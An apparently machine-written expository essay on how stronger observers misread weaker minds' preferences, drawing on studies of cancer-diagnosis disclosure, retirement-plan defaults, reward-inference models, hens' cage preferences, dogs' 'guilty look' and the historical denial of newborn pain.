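# How stronger minds misread the preferences of weaker ones, and what this predicts for superhuman AI

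## What counts as misreading another mind's preferences

People often have to judge what someone else wants while knowing more than that person does or having more control over what happens next. Doctors do this with patients, parents with children and farmers with hens, and computer programs now do it with their users. In 1961, for example, Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital and found that 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. But when Kelly and Friesen asked 100 cancer patients in 1950, 89 said they preferred to know. Tomori, Angelos and Bennett report both results in *Communication*. They add that the doctors said they had based their policy on experience, but the doctors' other answers suggested that personal and emotional reasons came first.

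The doctor here is the *observer*, the more capable or more powerful party, who forms a view of what another wants. The patient is the *target*, the less capable or less powerful party whose preferences the observer is modeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. Philosophers and economists disagree about what a preference consists of. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. Mentalists reply that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so one can exist without the other. An observer can be wrong on either account, because Samuelson's requires predicting what the target will choose and the mentalists' requires identifying a state of mind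 that the target's choices may express badly.

A *systematic error* tends in a predictable direction, so it doesn't average out over many judgements. If half of a group of doctors overestimate how much information their patients want and the other half underestimate it by the same amount, the average guess is still right, so the group's error isn't systematic. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) make the same distinction about people's mistakes about their own interests in *How are Preferences Revealed?*. Averaging many choices reveals something about what people want if their mistakes average close to zero, but it is misleading if the mistakes tend in one direction, as the authors think happens when workers put their retirement savings into their own employer's stock.

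Two differences between observer and target matter, and either can exist without the other. The *capability gap* is the difference in knowledge or reasoning ability. The *power gap* is the difference in control over what happens to the other. A doctor has both advantages over a patient. A chess engine has only the capability advantage over a club player, because it calculates far better but controls nothing in the player's life. A landlord may have only the power advantage over a tenant who is better informed.

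### Misreading and overriding

Oken's 90% measures doctors' policy, so it doesn't show whether they misread their patients' wishes. A doctor might know that a patient wants the diagnosis but withhold it for fear of the shock. This is paternalism, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because they believe this will serve the other's welfare, interests or values. None of these conditions requires the doctor to have read the patient's wishes correctly. A paternalistic act can therefore also involve a misreading, and the good intention gives nobody a reason to check for one.

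To detect misreading, researchers have to ask observers what they believe. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2015) did this in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, which surveyed 177 community doctors in Taiwan and 314 of their regular patients. The two groups differed little on disclosure: 94.3% of patients wanted full information about any prognosis, and 80% of doctors believed patients wanted this. But nearly 90% of patients said they would favour supportive care over life-prolonging treatment at the end of life, and only 15.8% of doctors believed this of them. About half the doctors thought their patients had no preference, and around a third thought they favoured prolonging life. A doctor in this last group who orders aggressive treatment believes the patient wants it. The patients had a mean age of 41 and were mostly imagining a terminal illness, and people interested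 in palliative care may have been more likely to reply, but selection would have to be very strong to produce a gap of more than 70 points.

An observer who misreads people's ends can also mistake strong paternalism for weak. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means would defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also overrides the ends. Making people wear seat belts is weak paternalism if they prefer safety to convenience and strong if they don't, so an observer who wrongly thinks they prefer safety will sincerely believe the provision is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. It notes that the designers may be mistaken that people prefer health to sugary drinks.

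Experience does not necessarily correct such mistakes. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) repeated the 1961 questionnaire and found that 97% of 264 hospital doctors now preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Doctors in both surveys named clinical experience as the main basis of their policy. Better cancer treatment by then could justify some of the change, but a doctor who never tells patients has little chance to learn what happens when they are told.

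How wrong the doctors of 1961 were also depends on who is asked and what the question is. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* reports that in polls of the American public in 1948, 1955 and 1962, only 60% to 64% said a person with cancer should be told the diagnosis. The poll question was about a hypothetical person, whereas Kelly and Friesen asked patients about themselves. According to Time magazine's report of their survey, 85 of their 100 cancer patients already knew the diagnosis, so most were endorsing something that had already happened to them.

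### Three standards for saying that an observer was wrong

We can check an observer's view of a target's preferences against what the target chooses, what the target says, and what the target would want if informed. These differ in the case of retirement saving in the United States. For example, an observer might conclude that an employee who has not joined her employer's savings plan does not want to save.

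Beshears and colleagues studied four companies that changed the default for joining their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months into the job. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% to 96% were in the plan at the same point. The options were the same under both systems, so an observer who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that similar workers had opposite preferences.

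What people say they want can differ from what they do. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. One possible reason is that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose that joining a savings plan takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later, and that an employee values anything in the future at half as much. Well ahead of time, joining is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to do it. On the day, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she puts it off. Her preferences differ between the two times, so the preference an observer sees depends on when they look.

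An employee's informed preference is what she would want with full information and no errors of reasoning. Many employers match workers' contributions, and workers over 59½ can withdraw the match without penalty, so it is hard to imagine that they would turn it down if informed, since doing so is a plain loss. Yet when researchers explained the match to non-participants in a two-page survey, it did not lead them to enrol. So the observer's reading fits what the employee chose under one default, but not what many such employees say or, at least for the older ones, what they would want if informed. When one firm required new staff to decide within 30 days whether to enrol, the enrolment rate was between those under the two defaults, somewhat closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. This is some evidence that what employees said reflected their preferences better than their failure to enrol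 did.

None of the standards is reliable on its own. Choices mislead when people make them passively, when the options are complicated, when people have little experience with them, when a seller has shaped the demand or when the consequences are far in the future. A *choice test*, an experiment that offers the target real alternatives and records which it takes or what it will give up for them, removes some of these problems and is often the best evidence available when the target cannot speak. Economists have long dismissed self-reports as mere talk, but Beshears and colleagues think this goes too far, since reports help to predict later behaviour. Informed preferences are hypothetical, and there is no easy way to work out what they would be. If the observer fills them in, it ends up checking its reading of the target against its own assumptions. An *adaptive preference*, one that the target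 formed by adjusting to limited options, makes both choices and self-reports harder to interpret.

Automated observers also adopt a standard, even if no one has argued for it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking served what users clicked on rather than what they said they wanted, most clearly for political posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that followed young adults' stated preferences differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did. Neither result shows that stated preferences are the true ones. The earlier paper warns that ranking by stated preferences could feed people more of what they already believe, although the later one found that such feeds gave about as much exposure to opposing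 views as the engagement feed.

A claim that one mind has misread another's preferences is strongest when more than one standard supports it. Beshears and colleagues similarly think governments should advise people only where different measures of their preferences tend to agree.

### Forward models, inverse models and the noisy-choice rule

An observer judging another mind's preferences usually has only some behaviour to go on. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes a *forward model*, which predicts choices from preferences and beliefs, from an *inverse model*, which infers preferences from choices. The inverse model relies on the forward one. To work out why someone took the soup, the observer needs a view of how people who like soup, and people who don't, would behave.

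The usual forward model in research on machines that learn what people want is the noisy-choice rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write it for a choice between A and B in this form:

P(A) = exp(β × value of A) / (exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B))

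β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. Under this rule, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β × (value of A − value of B)), so only the difference in value matters.

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which is roughly exp(1), so β times the difference in value is about 1. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 1, while one who assumes β = 5 infers a difference of 0.2, because such a careful chooser would pick B this often only if the options were nearly tied. Both observers predict the next choice equally well, since these choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. But if giving the person B would bring a side benefit worth 0.5 on the same scale, the first observer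 leaves the person with A and the second switches to B.

When there is little evidence, assuming too high a β does a different kind of damage. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and the true β is 1, so the person picks B by mistake 27% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1" are equally likely sees the person choose B once. If the observer assumes β = 1, they now favour the wrong answer by 2.7 to 1. If they assume β = 5, they favour it by exp(5), or 148 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the person's true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations, assuming too low a β did much less harm. They propose measuring β first, by giving people a goal whose value the researchers already know and watching how well they pursue it.

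People's mistakes can also be systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to be considered. An observer who assumes the person is rational apart from random errors concludes that the near reward must be worth almost as much as the far one, or more. In those simulations, using the wrong model of the person hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. Under several simulated biases, small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred preferences, at least where certain conditions were likely to hold. This suggests that a better model of the person is worth having even if it remains imperfect.

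### The main kinds of error

The short-sighted walker is a case of *over-attribution of rationality*, which means assuming that the target reasons or calculates better than it does and interpreting its choices on that basis. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) look for this error in AI systems. The related *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging someone who does not know it. *Underestimation* is the opposite error, assuming that the target has less feeling, understanding or preference than it does. *Projection* means using one's own preferences or reactions to estimate someone else's. It does not require one mind to be stronger, since equals do it to each other.

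Two further errors come more from the observer's position than from its knowledge. *Self-serving inference* is a belief about the target's preferences shaped by what the observer gains from holding it. *Observer-induced behaviour* is the target's response to the observer's presence or power, which the observer mistakes for evidence of something else.

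## Hens' cage floors and dogs' guilty looks

People who keep animals control almost everything that happens to the animals but cannot ask them what they want. They have to judge from an animal's body and behaviour, and they can misread either. The best-known misreading of a body concerns hens' feet.

### The committee and the chicken wire

In 1965 the Brambell Committee reported to the British government on the welfare of farm animals in intensive housing. It thought the floors of hens' cages were often unsatisfactory. It particularly criticized chicken wire, a thin netting with six-sided holes, because "the bird's foot is not well adapted to grip" it (quoted in Fraser and Matthews, *Preference and Motivation Testing*, 1997). The committee wanted a heavy rectangular metal mesh instead.

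So the committee used the shape of the hen's foot to decide what she should stand on. According to Hansard (1966), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister told MPs that the committee had openly based its standards on its own judgement of the animals' interests. It had no scientific findings to support them and thought they might soon need revision. The government took this as a reason not to make farmers spend heavily on new housing. It promised codes of practice instead, and said that research should generally come before detailed legal standards.

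In 1973, Hughes and Black kept hens in cages with two sections, each with a different floor, and recorded how long the birds spent on each. They compared four floors, two at a time. The hens were mostly indifferent, but they spent significantly more time on fine hexagonal mesh than on coarse rectangular mesh or perforated steel.

The hens' choices are weaker evidence against the committee than popular retellings suggest. A difference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, and still be small. Fraser and Matthews point out that preference tests are especially good at detecting small differences, because the same animals meet the options at the same time and in almost the same place, so little else varies. They describe the hens as having no strong preferences or aversions among the floors.

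Still, the result counts against the committee's reasoning. If hens had found chicken wire uncomfortably hard to grip, they should have spent less time on it than on the rectangular mesh, but they spent more. The committee probably got the hens' preference backwards, though the choice seems to have mattered little to them. The result doesn't settle which floor is better for hens' feet over months or years, since a hen might not notice slow damage.

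Later British rules avoided the problem by specifying how the floor must support the foot. *Additional conditions that apply to the keeping of laying hens*, a schedule to regulations from 2007, required the floor of a conventional cage to support each forward-facing claw. It allowed rectangular mesh with a slope of up to 8 degrees and other types of floor with a slope of up to 12 degrees.

### What hens choose and what they will pay

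In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) tested hens' preferences about the cage itself. Hens with continuous access to both a commercial battery cage and a large pen showed no preference between them. In another experiment, hens walked through a T-shaped maze where one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. Here they clearly preferred the run.

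These results don't conflict, since a pen and an outdoor run are different things. But the tests also measured different things. The maze recorded a decision, while the free-access test recorded how hens divided their time, which can be a poor guide to what they prefer. Fraser and Matthews cite a 1986 study by Nicol in which hens given a range of cage sizes always spent some time in the ones they liked less. The hens might have been patrolling their surroundings, or their preferences might have varied from bird to bird or hour to hour. Under the noisy-choice rule, an even split can mean that two options have nearly the same value, or that β is low and the behaviour reflects values only loosely. Hughes and Black also measured time, so their hens may have cared somewhat more about the floor than the figures suggest.

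Dawkins then made hens choose between space and flooring. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), they preferred a larger cage to a smaller one and a grass floor to a wire one, but they chose a smaller cage with grass over a larger one with wire. To reach litter, the loose material in which they scratch and dust-bathe, hens in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981) even entered cages in which they could hardly turn around.

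In the argument about wire, the committee was comparing one kind of metal floor with another, and the significant differences Hughes and Black found were also between metal floors. But hens cared a great deal about the floor when one of the options was grass or litter. They do want space, but in these tests they wanted something to scratch in more, whereas a person imagining life in a cage might think first of the lack of space.

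Choosing litter over wire doesn't show that a hen suffers without it, just as a person who prefers grapes to cherries doesn't suffer when there are only cherries. To measure how strongly hens want litter, Dawkins compared it with food, whose importance is easier to judge. She trained hens to choose between a cage with litter but no food and one with food but no litter, and tested them after zero, three or twelve hours without food. Their motivation to dust-bathe in the litter was about as strong as their motivation to eat after three hours without food.

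She also borrowed the idea of elasticity from economics. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount consumed divided by the percentage change in price. For an animal, the price can be effort or time. If a hen has to work 10% harder for each minute on litter and takes 2% less of it, her elasticity is −0.2. Economists would call her demand inelastic, as it tends to be for necessities. If she takes 20% less, her elasticity is −2, which is more typical of a luxury.

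In 1994, Matthews and Ladewig measured how hard pigs would work for a reward by having them press a plate with their noses. When food took 30 presses instead of 1, the pigs pressed far more and got a fairly constant amount. When the reward was contact with another pig, they didn't press enough to make up for the same increase, so they got less of it. Dawkins limited hens' time instead, giving them access to food and litter for only two, four or eight hours a day. With eight hours, the hens spent a good deal of time on the litter, but with two they cut this back in order to feed. Litter therefore ranks below food, as expected, since a hen can live without it. Neither experiment shows that litter or company is unimportant.

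Housing eventually moved towards what these tests suggested. The University of Bristol's *Improvements in Housing* reports that European law prohibited conventional battery cages from January 2012. Their replacements had to include a nest, litter and perches, and the space for each bird rose from 450 square centimetres, about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, to 750, slightly more than a full sheet. Well-meant reforms had not always matched the hens' preferences. Fraser and Matthews cite the animal welfare scientist Ian Duncan, who thought that many alternatives to intensive farming in the 1970s and 1980s owed more to public perceptions than to what the animals needed. Some designers wanted to return hens to nature, despite the predators, bad weather and parasites, while others tried to build them a palace with every conceivable feature.

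### What choice tests miss

A choice test relies on the animal's behaviour instead of the observer's guess, but the observer still decides which animals to test, what to offer them and how long to watch. Any of these decisions can make the result misleading.

The clearest problem is prior experience, which Dawkins found strongly influenced hens' choice between a cage and a run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but a few minutes in the run overcame this. An experimenter who stopped after the first trial would have concluded that hens prefer battery cages. Sometimes the effect lasts much longer. Fraser and Matthews describe sows that lived for three weeks in an apparatus with several kinds of flooring. The sows at first strongly preferred concrete, which they knew, to metal and plastic, and this preference faded only as they gained experience of the alternatives.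 They may have needed time to become confident about walking and lying on the new surfaces.

W. H. Thorpe, an expert on animal behaviour who served on the Brambell Committee, thought that people could fairly "ask" an animal which conditions it preferred if it had experienced more than one kind. His example was a group of African buffalo captured in Kenya in 1964 and kept in pens before their release into Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo went back towards the buildings and tried to get into their old paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the director's office. These buffalo had experienced both captivity and the wild. But they could not return to their home range, and the only alternative to the paddock was an unfamiliar park that smelled of lions, so their behaviour shows at most that they preferred the paddock to that park.

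Animals may also choose without considering what happens later. Duncan's example was the trap-nest, a box that closes behind a hen when she goes in to lay. She may spend several hours without food, water or company until someone lets her out, yet hens keep using these nests. They may still mind being trapped, because a hen looking for somewhere to lay acts on what she wants at that moment, much like the employee who keeps putting off joining a savings plan.

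An animal may be unable to sense some consequences of its choices or to learn from them. Many fish swim away from water with copper in it but fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that seriously harm or kill them. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour, but not by its colour or the size of the pellets. Similarly, if one floor caused foot sores over several months, hens might never connect the sores with the floor, and their choices would not reveal the harm.

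The form of the question matters as well. Early tests of whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete gave very inconsistent results, because the answer depends on what the pig is doing. Pigs like straw for foraging but hardly care about it while feeding from a dispenser. They lie on it in cool air and avoid it in warm air, and sows want it much more just before giving birth. Two experiments on how wide a stall sows prefer for giving birth reached opposite answers. In one, the stalls had solid walls and open ends, and sows tended to use the narrowest, which gave the most visual cover. In the other, sows had to back out of the stalls, and they strongly preferred the widest. Fraser and Matthews recommend repeating such experiments with somewhat different methods, so that a conclusion doesn't depend on one apparatus.

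Even with these limits, behavioural tests can correct experts. Some veterinarians claimed that electro-immobilisation, which uses a pulsed current to hold an animal still, made procedures such as shearing less distressing for sheep. In a 1986 study that Fraser and Matthews describe, Rushen had sheep walk down a runway to a pen, where he restrained some with the current and others without it. Over repeated trials, the sheep that got the current became harder to drive towards the pen than the others. A sheep under the current may look calm because it cannot struggle, so its stillness is not evidence of how it feels about the procedure.

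### The guilty look

Dog owners may also make this kind of mistake. Many say their dog looks guilty when it has broken a rule, and some think the look shows that it feels guilt. Feeling guilt would require the dog to judge its own action against a rule it has absorbed.

Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested this with 14 dogs. The owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz separately varied whether the dog had the opportunity to disobey and whether the owner, on returning, believed that it had. Owners scolded dogs that they thought had eaten the treat and gave the others a friendly greeting, so an obedient dog could be scolded and a disobedient one greeted warmly. Horowitz filmed the dogs and counted the behaviours that their owners had identified as part of the guilty look.

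The look was no more common in dogs that had disobeyed than in dogs that had obeyed, although it should have been if it showed awareness of a misdeed. Dogs showed more of these behaviours when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a larger effect on the obedient dogs than on the disobedient ones. Horowitz concluded that the look is a response to the owner's cues.

This is a case of *observer-induced behaviour*. The owner suspects the dog and scolds it, the dog reacts to the scolding, and the owner takes the reaction as a confession. The reaction is real, but the owner is wrong about its cause and is poorly placed to notice the mistake because the cause is their own scolding.

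Experience can make the belief stronger. Suppose an owner comes home 100 times, finds damage 20 times and scolds the dog only then. If the dog gives the look whenever she scolds it and never otherwise, she will see the look after every misdeed and at no other time. She learns nothing from the look that she didn't already know from the damage, though it seems like excellent evidence. If she ever scolds the dog when it has done nothing, it will give the look then too. Such a case could show her the mistake, but she will instead become more confident that the dog was guilty.

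The owner's error also changes what she thinks the dog wants. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* raises the possibility that the look is a learned response that shortens an unpleasant encounter. In that case the dog is trying to end the scolding, while the owner thinks it is acknowledging a rule. An owner who believes the dog understands what it did may scold it more and expect its behaviour to improve. Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one explains what it does, favours the simpler reading. Dogs may still feel guilt, but the experiment shows only that this expression is poor evidence of it.

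### Can owners tell before they scold?

Owners reasonably reply that their dogs look guilty before anyone has discovered the damage, in which case scolding can't be the whole explanation. A 2012 experiment by Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi tested this by asking owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food. Overall, the owners did better than chance.

Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action ...?*, give two reasons to doubt that owners relied on their dogs' greeting to tell whether the dogs had eaten the food. The experimenters had let the dogs decide whether to eat, and the owners had already watched their own dog in a baseline trial. An owner who knows that her dog usually steals food can guess correctly without looking at the dog. When Hecht and colleagues restricted the analysis to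 the owners most likely to be relying on the greeting, those owners could not reliably tell whether their dog had eaten. Hecht has since written that dogs show the look in many contexts and that the look alone does not mean a dog knows it has misbehaved.

Ostojić and colleagues therefore controlled whether the dog ate the food. They randomly assigned 96 dogs, each tested with its owner, to four groups of 24. The owner put down a piece of food, usually ham, forbade the dog to take it and left. The experimenter then either let the dog eat the food or took the food away. For half the dogs, the experimenter put food back in the same place before the owner returned, so there was no visible evidence of a theft. The owner watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to or touching it, then judged whether the dog had eaten the food or the experimenter had removed it.

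| What happened to the food | On the owner's return | Owners who said the dog had eaten it |
|---|---|---|
| The dog ate it | Food missing | 11 of 24 |
| The dog ate it | Food in place | 15 of 24 |
| The experimenter took it | Food missing | 15 of 24 |
| The experimenter took it | Food in place | 11 of 24 |

Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the food, 26 said so, but 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not eaten it also said their dogs had. Half of the 96 owners were therefore right, the accuracy expected from guessing. Seeing that the food was missing made no overall difference either.

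The experiment could have missed a modest ability, because with groups of this size the 95% margin of error on the difference between dogs that ate and dogs that didn't is about 20 percentage points either way. The earlier study also found that scolding had less effect on dogs that had disobeyed than on obedient ones. Ostojić and colleagues suggest that the disobedient dogs may have expected a scolding, while the obedient ones were surprised and more frightened. A dog that expects trouble might sometimes show it before its owner reacts. The look would then be a sign of fear about what the owner will do rather than guilt.

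### Judging the scene instead of the dog

Viewers with no stake in the matter also misjudge dogs, and scolding doesn't cause their mistakes. In 2025 Molinaro and Wynne published two studies of how people judge dogs' emotions from video. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* describes the one that appeared in *Anthrozoös*. The researchers filmed a dog in situations they expected it to enjoy, such as being offered a treat or a leash, and in others they expected it to dislike, such as being mildly told off or seeing a vacuum cleaner. They showed people the videos with and without the surroundings visible. They then edited the videos so that the dog's reaction to something pleasant appeared to be a reaction to something unpleasant, and vice versa.

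Viewers' ratings of the dog's mood depended on its surroundings. When the dog seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, viewers said it was feeling bad and agitated. When it did exactly the same thing in front of a leash, they said it was happy and calm.

ASU News blames the misreadings partly on people's habit of projecting human emotions onto dogs, but the editing experiment doesn't show that. Few people are afraid of vacuum cleaners, so a viewer who expects a dog to dislike one is using a belief about dogs, and usually a sensible one. Context is useful evidence when an expression is hard to read. The viewers' mistake was giving it so much weight that the dog's behaviour hardly affected their answers, so they would misjudge a dog that liked vacuum cleaners.

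The other study, *Paw-spective shift* (Molinaro and Wynne, 2025), tested something closer to projection by asking whether people in a good mood see dogs as happier. The researchers assigned students to look at seven positive, neutral or negative pictures and then had them rate nine short videos of three dogs against a black background. In the first experiment, with 291 students, the pictures showed people, objects and landscapes. These changed the students' moods a great deal but had no detectable effect on the ratings. The mood wore off during the survey, but this doesn't explain the result, because ratings of the first video didn't differ either.

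In the second experiment, 296 students saw pictures of dogs. This time the pictures had an effect, in the opposite direction to projection. Students who had seen the positive pictures rated the dogs in the videos as feeling worse than students who had seen the negative ones did. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It was clear for videos of dogs in a neutral state but absent for videos of dogs in a negative state.

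Molinaro and Wynne considered several existing explanations, but none fully fitted the results. Mood alone probably isn't the cause, since the general pictures also changed people's moods strongly without changing their ratings. Perhaps a resting dog looks a little glum to someone who has just seen several delighted ones. The study used only three dogs. Nobody knows for certain how those dogs felt, so the study measures what shifts people's judgements, not how accurate those judgements are. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that observers always see their own feelings in an animal.

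### Why hens and dogs need different experiments

The Brambell Committee was wrong about how a hen's foot works on wire. Dog owners mistake a dog's reaction to them for guilt. More observation can correct the committee's kind of mistake, because a hen's foot works the same way whatever the committee believes. Observers only need to watch hens on two different floors for long enough.

Watching for longer doesn't help dog owners, because they bring the same suspicion and tone of voice to every observation. Horowitz could separate the dog's conduct from the owner's reaction only by letting some owners hold false beliefs about what their dogs had done. Ostojić and colleagues kept the owners silent instead, but they still worry that the experimenter who stayed in the room may have influenced the dogs. Dogs may forget or ignore a command when another person intervenes, and a few might have taken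 a tap beside the food as permission to eat it. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with a machine that removes and replaces the food.

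## Newborn pain and the habit of assuming less mind

Dog owners read guilt into a look that doesn't show it. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors made the opposite mistake with newborn babies and underestimated their capacity to feel pain. They took crying and grimacing for reflexes, and into the 1980s they operated on some babies with little or no anaesthesia.

The belief that newborns feel little or no pain was not ancient. In 1656 the surgeon Franz Wiertz wrote that a newborn's skin must be more tender than an adult's, and that a premature baby must suffer twice as much. He is quoted in a 2013 history by Rodkey and Pillai Riddell, which *In 1985, A Newborn Underwent Heart Surgery Without Pain Relief* (Felton, 2025) draws on. Rodkey and Pillai Riddell attribute part of the later change in view to Darwin, who grouped infants with animals and the insane as creatures whose emotional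 expressions were only reflexes reinforced by habit.

### The pinprick experiments

In 1873 Alfred Genzmer reported pricking nearly 60 infants with pins. He pricked premature babies on the nose, upper lip and hands until they bled, and wrote that they showed no discomfort. He noticed that their eyes sometimes became wetter but dismissed this as unrelated. He concluded that newborns hardly feel pain.

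Chamberlain's history *Babies Don't Feel Pain* (1999) is openly partisan, but it describes in detail the experiments that followed. At Johns Hopkins University in 1917, Margaret Blanton found that half of a group of sleeping babies moved the hand and forearm when pricked on the wrist. When someone drew blood from a baby's big toe, the baby raised its other foot and pushed. Blanton concluded that newborns were more advanced than people had thought.

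In 1925 the Shermans pricked newborns on the cheeks, thighs and calves, and found that it took less and less to get a reaction over the first twelve days. This suggested that babies are born rather insensitive. But the Shermans did not account for the anaesthetic drugs that all the mothers had received during labour, so some of the rise in sensitivity may have been the drugs wearing off.

Myrtle McGraw's 1941 study had the most influence. She pricked 75 children with a blunt safety pin at intervals from birth to age four and made about 2,000 observations. A few newborns did not respond, but the usual response was "diffuse bodily movements accompanied by crying, and possibly a local reflex". McGraw concluded that babies have a weak sense of pain for the first week to ten days, and that their cerebral cortex is too immature for them to locate pain. According to Gizmodo, the babies who did not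 react had been fed and swaddled.

McGraw's forward model was poor because she expected a baby in pain to react roughly as an adult would, by pulling away the part that hurts. A newborn has little control over its limbs, so it may be unable to aim a movement however much the pin hurts. It can cry, and most of these babies did. A blunt pin is also much milder than a scalpel, so even a correct finding that pinpricks barely hurt would have been little evidence about surgery.

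Later pinprick studies are evidence against a period of weak sensation. In 1974 Rich and colleagues tested 124 full-term newborns, and all moved their limbs within six pricks, usually with a grimace or a cry. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that babies born before 30 weeks withdrew a limb at an especially light touch and became more sensitive when the touch was repeated. But withdrawal can be a spinal reflex, so it shows that the nerves were working without showing that the babies felt pain.

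Doctors also had professional reasons to doubt infant pain. Fernández-Fontecha (2025), in *Infant Pain Denial*, traces this doubt from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics, and argues that ideas about children's pain came partly from competition among these disciplines for recognition.

### Operating on babies who could not move

Jeffrey Lawson was born in February 1985 at 26 weeks, weighing 680 grams. Surgeons operated to close a blood vessel near his heart that should have closed after birth. The anaesthetist gave him pancuronium, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned this only after he died. When she asked, the anaesthetist told her, "It has never been shown that premature babies have pain".

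A paralysed baby cannot cry, grimace or pull away, so, like the sheep that lay still under an electric current, it can't show distress. A surgeon could do this operation for years without seeing any sign that the babies were in pain.

It is hard to say how many doctors believed that newborns felt nothing. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, describe a widespread belief that newborns might not feel pain, and say that minimal or no anaesthesia was common, especially for premature babies, even though textbooks advised against it. According to *Fetal Pain*, a narrative review, doctors in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that babies were insensitive. Each account was probably true of some doctors. A doctor who thought the baby would suffer but feared the drug more was overriding the baby's interest in relief. Jeffrey's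 anaesthetist, at least, seems to have doubted that the baby felt any pain.

### Anand's trials

In the 1980s Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues in Oxford measured how newborns' bodies responded to surgery. A preliminary study of 29 babies found large hormonal and metabolic changes. These stress responses were three to five times as great as adults', though they ended sooner. Anand and Hickey thought the newborns' light anaesthesia might explain the difference.

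The group then ran randomised trials. In the best known, *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), 16 babies had the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson. All received a paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger rises in adrenaline and other stress hormones. They broke down more muscle protein on the second and third days and had circulatory and metabolic complications afterwards.

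Sixteen babies are enough to detect a big difference in hormones but too few to measure how much fentanyl improves survival. A later trial in newborns having heart surgery gave stronger evidence about survival. None of the 30 babies who received deep anaesthesia with the opioid sufentanil died after the operation, compared with 4 of the 15 who received lighter anaesthesia with halothane and morphine.

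None of this proves that the babies felt pain, as Anand and Hickey acknowledge. A body can release stress hormones in response to an injury that nobody feels. Their review also covers circumcision experiments that give more direct evidence. In one randomised study, 90% of circumcised babies showed changes in behavioural state for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. In another, babies given a local anaesthetic did not show these changes, and they were less irritable and easier to settle for two days afterwards. A local anaesthetic blocks signals from the wound but does nothing about being undressed and held down, so the wound must have caused most of the distress.

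Practice changed partly because of the trials and partly because of Jill Lawson. According to OUPblog, she sent dozens of letters and met with condescension before The Washington Post published her story. In *To know where we came from*, Andersen (2020) considers personal stories like hers as important as the research. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors could now safely give newborns anaesthesia during surgery. British paediatricians gave Anand a prize, but a group of MPs accused him of torturing babies and newspapers attacked him for operating without anaesthesia. The newspapers later printed apologies, according to the summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*.

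Doctors were slower to adopt pain relief for smaller procedures. In a 1993 survey of family doctors in Ontario, only one in four of those who performed circumcisions used an anaesthetic. Half of the doctors still thought anaesthetics were unsafe for this, and 35% thought babies didn't remember the operation. More recently, *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the protocol for a British trial, reports that babies in intensive care undergo an average of ten painful procedures a day and receive specific pain relief for less than 25% of them. Even that figure includes non-drug comforts such as being held against the mother's skin.

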